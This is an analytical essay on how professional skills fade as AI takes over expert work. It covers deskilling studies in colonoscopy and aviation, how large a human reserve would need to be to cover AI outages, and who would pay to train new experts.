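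Very experienced doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth after three months of using AI, but there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 74% more of these examinations in the second period, so the patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. About two-thirds of the fall came from five doctors whose detection rate had been unusually high, at 37.5%, and such high rates tend to fall on their own.

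*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is only half convincing, because one of those measures, the number of adenomas found per examination, fell by a fifth, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

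The result I find hardest to explain by lost skill alone is what happened when the AI was on.

In those examinations the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, still a lower share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

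Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later tested the question differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
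|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the trial is too small to rule out a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may not last once AI is removed. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may improve over that time for other reasons.

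An effect that disappears would suggest that people lose attention or persistence before they lose knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports this with randomised experiments on 1,222 people doing arithmetic and reading tasks. People who had AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. For a reserve facing a failure that lasts weeks, lost attention is much less serious than lost knowledge, because attention may come back in the first few days. In a two-hour outage, lost attention could be just as harmful.

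Skills probably also fade at different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a model of forgetting to four cases and found rates that differed by a factor of about 25. Physical procedures such as flying faded slowly, while weakly learned knowledge faded fast. One of the four cases is the Polish study, so that study's problems also affect the estimates.

There is even less evidence on never-skilling. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they compared only six doctors. None of these studies followed anyone who had gone five or ten years without doing the work alone, as experts kept in reserve would have after AI overtook their profession.

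### Pilots and navigators

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a normal flight. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Nobody on the ground could have helped in that time. Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. American airline pilots must also make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, and they are tested regularly in simulators.

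A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues shows that pilots' thinking skills need more upkeep than their manual ones. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation step by step. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If medicine is similar, surgeons may keep their manual skills for longer than physicians keep their ability to diagnose patients.

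In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was so much better. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015, largely from concern that an enemy could jam or attack the satellites. A satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres and a navigator with a sextant may be off by a mile or two, but a sextant is still accurate enough for crossing an ocean.

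This skill was unusually easy to restore. The first new classes took about three hours, the method was in textbooks, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. A profession that depends on tacit knowledge would find it much harder to restart training after 17 years without it. The Navy could also teach every officer a little, but that approach would not suit a skill that takes ten years to learn.

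### Practice in simulators

Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to learn from on the job, and some of what they learn carries over to real patients. In a small randomised trial from 2002, surgical trainees who had practised in virtual reality were 29% faster at part of a real gallbladder operation and made about a sixth as many errors as those who had not. More recently, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* tested trainees who stitched kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. These trainees outperformed others with the guidance on, and still did when it was off. That suggests AI can teach a manual skill without making people dependent on it, but all the tests used the same training model, so they don't show how the trainees would do in an operation.

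How often people practise strongly affects how well they perform. In a 2019 trial of resuscitation training, 58% of the hospital staff who practised every month performed excellently after a year, compared with 15% of those who practised once a year. Monthly practice is easy to arrange when a session takes a few minutes on a dummy, but much harder when a whole surgical team has to rehearse a four-hour operation.

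The main weakness of simulators is that people know a test is coming. In another experiment, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. A reserve that rehearses the same power cut every March will be less prepared for one it doesn't expect. It would learn more if a hospital sometimes switched its AI off without warning, on a quiet day and with the AI ready to be switched back on.

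Radiologists can keep up their skills more easily than surgeons, because an old scan with a known outcome is nearly as good for practice as a new one. British doctors who read mammograms already work through sets of difficult scans twice a year and see how they compare with colleagues. Conversations with frightened patients and diseases that haven't appeared yet are harder to simulate, so a reserve of human experts needs to do some real clinical work to prepare for them.

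Its members can get that safely by making their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, as they would when checking it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that some hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. The way AI gives help may matter too. In a school experiment that *The enrichment paradox* cites, pupils who practised mathematics with an AI later did worse without it, but the decline disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers.

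### How many people a reserve needs

The size of a reserve depends on how many cases can't wait until the AI is back. If K is the number of cases that fall due during the failure, the reserve needed is

R = K / (c × D × s)

where D is the length of the failure in days, c is the number of cases one unaided expert can handle in a working day and s is the share of days that each expert works.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country takes 200,000 medical scans a day. Doctors need 20,000 of the results within a day, another 40,000 within a week and the rest within three months. A radiologist without AI reads 50 scans a day and works five days a week, except in a one-day emergency, when everyone comes in. If the AI fails for 19 days, the scans due in that time are the 380,000 most urgent ones and the 480,000 one-week scans taken in the first 12 days. The total (K) is 860,000 scans, and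 reading them takes about 1,270 radiologists (R).

| Length of failure | Scans that fall due | Reserve needed | Share of a full profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20,000 | 400 | 7% |
| 19 days, as in June 2026 | 860,000 | 1,270 | 23% |
| 120 days, about as long as in Ireland | 11.1 million | 2,600 | 46% |
| Permanent | All | 5,600 | 100% |

The reserve can be much smaller than the profession because most scans can wait and a restored AI could quickly clear a backlog of millions. Both reasons weaken the longer the failure lasts. Planning for a permanent failure would mean keeping the whole profession, which is hard to justify for something so unlikely. A smaller reserve would still help if the failure were permanent, since it would include people who could teach the next generation.

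These figures are probably too low. If people in the reserve are out of practice and each read 40 scans a day instead of 50, the reserve needs to be a quarter larger. The calculation also assumes that hospitals have a working network to send scans to whoever is free. Surgeons, however, have to be at the hospital. Covering one specialty day and night takes about five surgeons per hospital, so a country with 500 hospitals would need 2,500 in that specialty, even if they hardly ever had to operate.

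If members serve for 30 years, a reserve of 1,270 loses about 42 a year. If a fifth of trainees drop out, the country has to admit about 53 a year to replace them, compared with about 233 for the full profession. But people may not stay for 30 years in a job that consists mostly of waiting. If they leave after ten, the country has to admit almost 160 a year, about two-thirds of what the full profession needs.

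Members of a reserve therefore need something useful to do between failures. If each spends one day a week reading scans unaided before the AI does, together they will read under 5% of the country's scans, and their trainees will need about as many again. They could spend the other four days auditing the AI, investigating complaints and explaining its decisions to patients. The same group could then do most of the jobs that remain for human experts, so the country would not have to train a separate group for each.

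### When an old skill can be allowed to lapse

Preserving every skill that AI replaces would be a mistake. Tanner reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, "don't know how to open the abdomen" and so could not deal with complications. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. The skill he had wanted to preserve mattered less because the newer techniques had improved enough to treat the complications too.

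Chehade's account is one surgeon's recollection and doesn't hold as a general rule. Surgeons still switch from keyhole to open surgery when an operation goes badly, and they usually open the abdomen of a patient who is bleeding heavily from a gunshot wound. But the pattern is real, and it may well recur with AI. If an AI misreads one scan in a thousand this year and a better version misreads one in a hundred thousand, a human who can rescue those cases becomes less useful.

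Better technology is most likely to handle a failure of older technology when the failure affects one patient and the technology still works. A better surgical robot can stop a bleed that an older one couldn't, but it can't do anything during a power cut. Progress can even make a failure of the whole system worse, because people come to depend on the technology for more of their work, and after 20 years of better robots, fewer surgeons know how to operate without one.

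Even then, a backup system is sometimes better protection than trained people. Hospitals prepare for power cuts by buying generators rather than training surgeons to operate without electricity. A generator works well as a backup because it is separate from the public supply, costs little compared with a surgeon and is easy to test every month. A backup AI could be as good a substitute if it ran on its own hardware, came from a different developer and had already kept the work going through several real failures. The Navy went back to sextant training in 2015 because satellite navigation had no such backup.

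Surgeons trained in open operations were still working during most of the 15 to 20 years in which keyhole surgery improved, so hospitals could call on them when a keyhole operation failed. A profession that stopped training people today would have similar cover at first, but that cover would shrink every year as people retired. The profession could sensibly let an old skill lapse if a separate backup proved reliable while enough people with the skill were still working.

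## Who would pay to train experts as AI approaches their level

Even a small reserve of experts needs new members every year, and somebody has to pay for the decade or so each spends in training. Employers have paid for much of it because juniors did useful work while they learned. As AI takes over that work, a country could end up with too few experts even if everyone agrees it needs them, because no single employer gains enough from training them.

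### Why firms may train too few experts

In 1964 the economist Gary Becker explained why employers are reluctant to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere. Suppose a law firm spends $300,000 turning a graduate into a lawyer whose work is worth $250,000 a year, and hopes to recover the money by paying her $180,000. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer $240,000 and still make a profit. The first firm has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it gets little of its money back.

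The lawyer could in principle pay for the training herself, since she ends up with the higher salary. But few graduates have $300,000, and a bank can't repossess a skill if she doesn't repay a loan. A promise to repay the firm later is not much better, because she could leave once she is trained. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a novice who learns everything a master chef knows and then leaves to open a restaurant.

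Firms got round this by recovering training costs from juniors' work. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) describes an optimal contract in which the apprentice works inefficiently hard for little or no pay, conditions familiar to junior bankers and hospital residents. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano notes that a law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. The firm recovered its costs before she could leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for her training first and hope that she stays.

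Even a firm that is sure it will need seniors can hope that others will train them, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to hire. On the blog emptysqua.re, a writer who mentored dozens of beginners at the database company MongoDB discusses a proposal by two Microsoft executives to have juniors and senior engineers direct AI agents together in pairs. The writer liked the idea but asked why any company would pay for it when it could hire juniors away from other companies that had trained them.

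Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, describe a coordination failure that a better contract between one firm and one junior would not fix. In their model, people learn by doing junior tasks, and those who learn enough become managers, who use AI to create new tasks for the next juniors. Each firm is too small to affect how fast people across the industry learn, so it ignores this when deciding what to automate, and a junior can't change that decision by accepting lower pay.

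If people can learn enough on the job, the same industry can settle into either of two patterns. In the first, firms leave many tasks to juniors, who become skilled managers and create more tasks. In the second, firms automate nearly everything, so few people learn. Cheaper AI helps an industry in the first pattern but pushes one in the second towards no learning at all. Firms earn about the same profit in both, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from the second, so employers would have little reason to move the industry out of it.

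This model assumes that creating new tasks takes skilled human managers. If AI could create them alone, an industry could lose its managers without producing less.

### When junior work no longer pays for training

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, calculate how far AI can advance before training is at risk. In their model, the novice has no savings and can leave at any time, so the senior passes on knowledge gradually in exchange for work. AI does the simplest work almost for free, and it may make experts more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes these two effects as a race between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a novice must know to be more useful than AI, and the ceiling is what a fully trained graduate can produce with AI's help. The senior can trade only the knowledge in between for the novice's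 work.

Garicano's rule, which comes from this model, is that training is safe while a graduate produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who just outperforms AI. An earlier version of the paper used AI's own output instead of the novice's, which is nearly the same. Above that ratio, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the graduate produces 300 and the novice 100, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI improves until a novice must produce 150 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2, and the graduate would have to produce about 408 to restore the guarantee.

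A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose the novice works unpaid and could leave at any time to earn what they can already produce. To keep them, the senior has to teach just enough for that amount to grow each year at the discount rate, r. If the novice starts at an output of X and graduates at G, training lasts ln(G/X)/r years, and the novice's work is worth

X × ln(G/X) / r

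to the senior at the start. A lower X makes the training longer but the work less valuable. The senior does best by starting the novice at G/e, and training then lasts 1/r years.

With r at 10% and a graduate who produces $300,000 a year, the best starting level is about $110,000. AI that can do only $100,000 worth of work therefore changes nothing. Once AI passes $110,000, the novice has to start at AI's level.

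| Output needed to match AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the novice's work to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $150,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | $1.04 million |
| $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| $250,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.46 million |
| $290,000 | 1.03 | 4 months | $0.10 million |

At a ratio of 2, the guarantee no longer holds, but the senior loses only about 6%. If AI also raised the graduate's output to $313,000, the senior would lose nothing. So a ratio below e means training is at risk, not that it will collapse. But as AI approaches the graduate's level, anyone who can outperform it must already know nearly everything the graduate knows. The ratio then approaches 1, and the senior has almost no knowledge left to sell.

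Training would stop before that because the formula leaves out the costs of teaching. If recruiting and supervising a novice costs $500,000, the senior stops training novices once AI can produce about $245,000 of work a year, even though a graduate would still produce about $55,000 a year more than AI.

Under the same model, there is no reason to regret the end of training once AI matches the graduate. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that if apprenticeships disappeared, robots would carry on "without the added benefit of advanced human knowledge". His remark assumes that human knowledge would still add a benefit, which people who expect AI to overtake senior experts deny.

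### Learning from weaker mentors

Training can also get worse while the number of junior jobs stays the same. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models people who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. Each expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't. Novices have no savings and can't borrow, so the most they can offer a sought-after mentor is to work for free.

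When AI takes over some routine tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire go to weaker experts, who previously couldn't find any at a wage worth paying. Everyone still has a job, and output rises immediately. But more of the next generation learns from weaker mentors and later teaches others what it learned.

If each expert employs n novices, output in the long run grows by a factor of

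n^θ

per generation, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps to 68% above its previous path, but growth per generation falls from 30% to 10%. After three generations the gain has gone, and output stays below the old path from then on. The example's discount rate suggests generations of ten years, so this takes about 30 years. Ide chose the figures to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast.

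The best experts automate too much because they can't charge novices for the full value of learning from them. A novice displaced from a leading surgeon's team may lose far more in future earnings than the surgeon saves by automating, but has no way to pay the surgeon enough to keep the place. If people care enough about later generations, this excess automation lowers total welfare.

Ide also describes cases where automation does no harm. AI may save a leading expert so much time that she takes on more projects and more juniors in total, or it may take over only tasks that teach juniors nothing. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of juniors better, but nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go. The nearest evidence comes from other shocks. For example, a 2006 study by Paul Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market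 started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research for years afterwards.

The warning is weaker if AI overtakes the experts. In the model, only human experts can direct production, and novices can learn only from them. If AI directs the work better, growth no longer depends on how fast human skill spreads. In a footnote, Ide considers the milder possibility that AI makes some expertise obsolete, and replies that people would still need judgment to tell when AI is reliable. That is true only until AI passes the supervision threshold. If AI overtook experts 20 years after the change in Ide's example, the country would have had 20 years of higher output and would never reach the years in which it was worse off.

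### Whether good advice can destroy shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines knowledge that a whole community shares. A doctor needs to understand both how a disease works and what is wrong with her patient. When she studies a hard case, she learns about both, and some of what she learns adds to what all doctors know. But her reward comes only from treating the patient. If AI accurately identifies what the patient needs, she studies less and adds less to this shared knowledge, while existing knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change.

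With the notation simplified, if K is the stock of shared knowledge, the next generation's stock is

1 / (v + 1/(K + L))

where L is what people learn and v is how fast the world changes. With invented values of 0.1 for v and 5 for both K and L, the stock stays at 5. If AI's advice halves L, the stock sinks towards 3.9. It doesn't stop there, because studying a patient is less useful to someone who knows less about medicine, so L falls again. If people stopped learning altogether, the stock would fall to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2, and eventually towards zero.

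Shared knowledge collapses completely only if AI's advice is accurate enough and people's effort is very sensitive to its rewards, falling by more than 4% when the return to learning falls by 1%. Working hours usually respond far less than that to pay, though learning may be different. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that compulsory medical training limits how far effort can fall. In medicine, a decline in shared knowledge is therefore a more plausible danger than its complete loss.

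They propose that regulators make AI's advice less accurate so that people keep learning. If knowledge is already low, the regulator would first withhold the advice completely for a time. Today's patients would get worse treatment as a result, which would be very hard to justify to them when a government could pay people to learn instead.

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model belongs to one generation and learns for the same private reward. Evolutionary anthropologists have argued that humans live long past childbearing partly because grandmothers helped provide for children. Older experts play a similar role in professions. They teach, set standards and correct mistakes whether or not AI has made studying less rewarding for juniors. In the example above, if these experts contributed 1 unit of learning in each generation and nobody else contributed,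 the stock would settle at about 2.7 instead of zero.

Robbins is right that a few dedicated experts would prevent complete collapse, but if a profession stops training juniors, its older experts will last for perhaps 30 or 40 years. Robbins wants medicine, law and engineering to create posts in which experienced people check and correct the knowledge AI produces, and those people would eventually need successors.

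The assumption made by Acemoglu and colleagues is the easiest to test of those that keep humans necessary in these models. In their main model, only human learning renews general knowledge. If AI contributed 5 units by itself in the example, the stock would stay at 5 with no human learning. In an extension where AI can also add knowledge, more accurate advice still does damage, but only as long as AI can't fully replace what people contribute. That condition is already doubtful in mathematics, where AI has proved famous theorems. It is more likely to hold in medicine, where much new knowledge comes from treating patients and following them for years.

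### Who could pay instead

Firms won't pay for most of what experts would do after AI overtakes them. A hospital gains little from training someone who may later investigate another hospital's AI or take over in a national outage. Even before AI overtakes experts, a hospital may train too few of them. A good funding scheme would therefore keep training going if AI overtakes experts late, and let the country cut back quickly to a small group if that happens early.

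| Remedy | Who pays | If AI overtakes late | If AI overtakes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised junior posts | Taxpayers and firms | Firms keep hiring, though some would have hired anyway | The state can stop funding new posts within a year |
| Levy on payrolls | Employers in the field | Firms that poach share the cost | Revenue falls as firms cut staff |
| Mandated training places | Firms and their clients | Competitors can't avoid training | Firms keep paying until the rule changes |
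| Publicly funded residencies | Taxpayers | Training continues whatever firms expect | The state can shrink them to a reserve |
| Contracts that tie trainees to a firm | Trainees | Firms recover their costs | Trainees have taken low pay for a skill few employers want |
| Voluntary hiring | Each firm | Too few join in if poaching is easy | Firms stop when they choose |

The subsidy that a junior post needs depends on what employers expect from AI. If a junior costs a net $60,000 a year and a senior is worth $500,000, Lambert and Schindler's formula gives a break-even subsidy of $10,000 a year. The subsidy rises to $45,000 if the firm expects AI to reduce a senior's value to $150,000, and to the full $60,000 if it expects seniors to be worth nothing. A government that wants training to continue as a precaution should therefore expect to pay most when employers are most convinced that training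 is pointless, even if they are wrong. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme already refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment, according to Silicon Continent.

Based on his model, Ide suggests subsidising junior posts that come with good mentors, and taxing or limiting some uses of AI that replace juniors. If a subsidy instead creates a thousand junior jobs at firms with mediocre seniors, employment figures will look healthy while skill declines. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones at the same rate. They argue against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work for juniors.

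A levy deals more directly with poaching, since a firm that trains nobody still has to contribute. Britain charges employers 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million and lets them spend the money on apprenticeships. emptysqua.re suggests a larger levy for software firms, and it would have to be much larger. If senior careers last 30 years and training takes ten, a profession needs about one trainee for every three seniors. At $60,000 a year each, trainees cost $20,000 a year per senior, which is 10% of a $200,000 salary and 20 times the British rate. Employers may also spend the money on existing staff. Many British firms did so after the levy was introduced in 2017, including to train managers, and the number of new apprentices fell. Firms also pay less of a payroll levy as they replace people with AI, so a levy meant to last after AI surpasses senior experts would have to fall on AI spending.

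Requiring firms to take trainees would stop them from leaving training to their competitors. A regulator could, for instance, make a law firm's licence depend on having one trainee for every three seniors. But a firm that doesn't want trainees can hire them and teach them very little, so someone would have to inspect the training. And if AI overtakes senior experts early, then until the rule is repealed it would keep drawing young people into a profession that no longer needs them.

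Trainees could also pay for their own training. Rayo mentions requiring graduates to work for lower pay for an extended period, and emptysqua.re proposes contracts that tie them to the employer for several years, which it half-seriously compares to indentured servitude. Such contracts solve Becker's problem, but they stop people from moving to jobs where they would be more useful. The blog's author thinks Silicon Valley overtook the Boston area largely because Californian engineers could change employers easily. The contracts also leave trainees with much of the risk that AI overtakes them early. A state loan that people repay only from what they later earn as experts would be fairer, because taxpayers would bear that risk.

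Rayo prefers better education, so that graduates start their first job more useful than AI. This could work while the floor is low. In the earlier example, though, universities would have to bring students from $110,000 of output to $250,000 as AI improved, which would mean teaching much of what people now learn at work. A blogger at emptysqua.re doubts that any course can simulate a workplace realistically enough.

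Publicly funded residencies seem the best fit for experts the public needs but firms don't. Medicare already pays for much of the residency training in American hospitals. A reserve would also be fairly cheap. The 53 trainees a year needed to maintain the radiology reserve in the earlier example would cost at most $53 million a year, if each trained for ten years at a net cost of $100,000 a year. The main danger is that one authority makes the decision for everyone. Congress capped the number of residents Medicare supports at most hospitals in 1997 and has raised the cap only slightly since, despite complaints of a doctor shortage. A ministry that trusted a forecast that AI would surpass senior experts in 2028 could make a bigger mistake in a single budget.

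### What IBM did

Some firms say they will train juniors voluntarily. In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company was tripling its entry-level hiring, including for software developers. IBM later specified that the plan covered the United States in 2026. LaMoreaux acknowledged that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten them, and its junior developers now spend less time on routine coding. Fortune (2026) reported that she was hiring juniors because companies that cut junior posts will later run short of mid-level managers. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), IBM estimates that hiring such managers from competitors costs 30% more.

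This is a sensible business reason, whether or not IBM cares about the profession. But if competitors pay 30% more for experienced staff, IBM's trainees can get that premium by leaving. As in Becker's problem, IBM will have to pay it too or find other ways to keep them.

It is also hard to tell how many people IBM has hired. The company declined to give figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, and no count seems to have appeared since. Tripling could mean going from 200 people to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. Three months before the announcement, IBM had said it would lay off a low single-digit percentage of its staff. It employed about 270,000 people at the end of 2024, so even 1% would be about 2,700 jobs (Fortune, 2025). IBM expected its American headcount to stay roughly flat after new hiring, so it may be replacing some experienced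 staff with beginners. That would still train people, but it wouldn't be the expansion the headlines suggested.

Other large employers are instead cutting entry-level hiring. Hooijberg (2026), in *Entry-level hiring is declining. What could go wrong?*, argues, much as IBM does, that junior posts produce a company's future leaders. He also reports that the accounting firm PwC took on 200 fewer graduates and school-leavers in Britain in 2025, and that its American business planned to cut entry-level associates by almost a third by 2028. The executive who announced the British cut is an example of such a leader, having joined PwC as a graduate.
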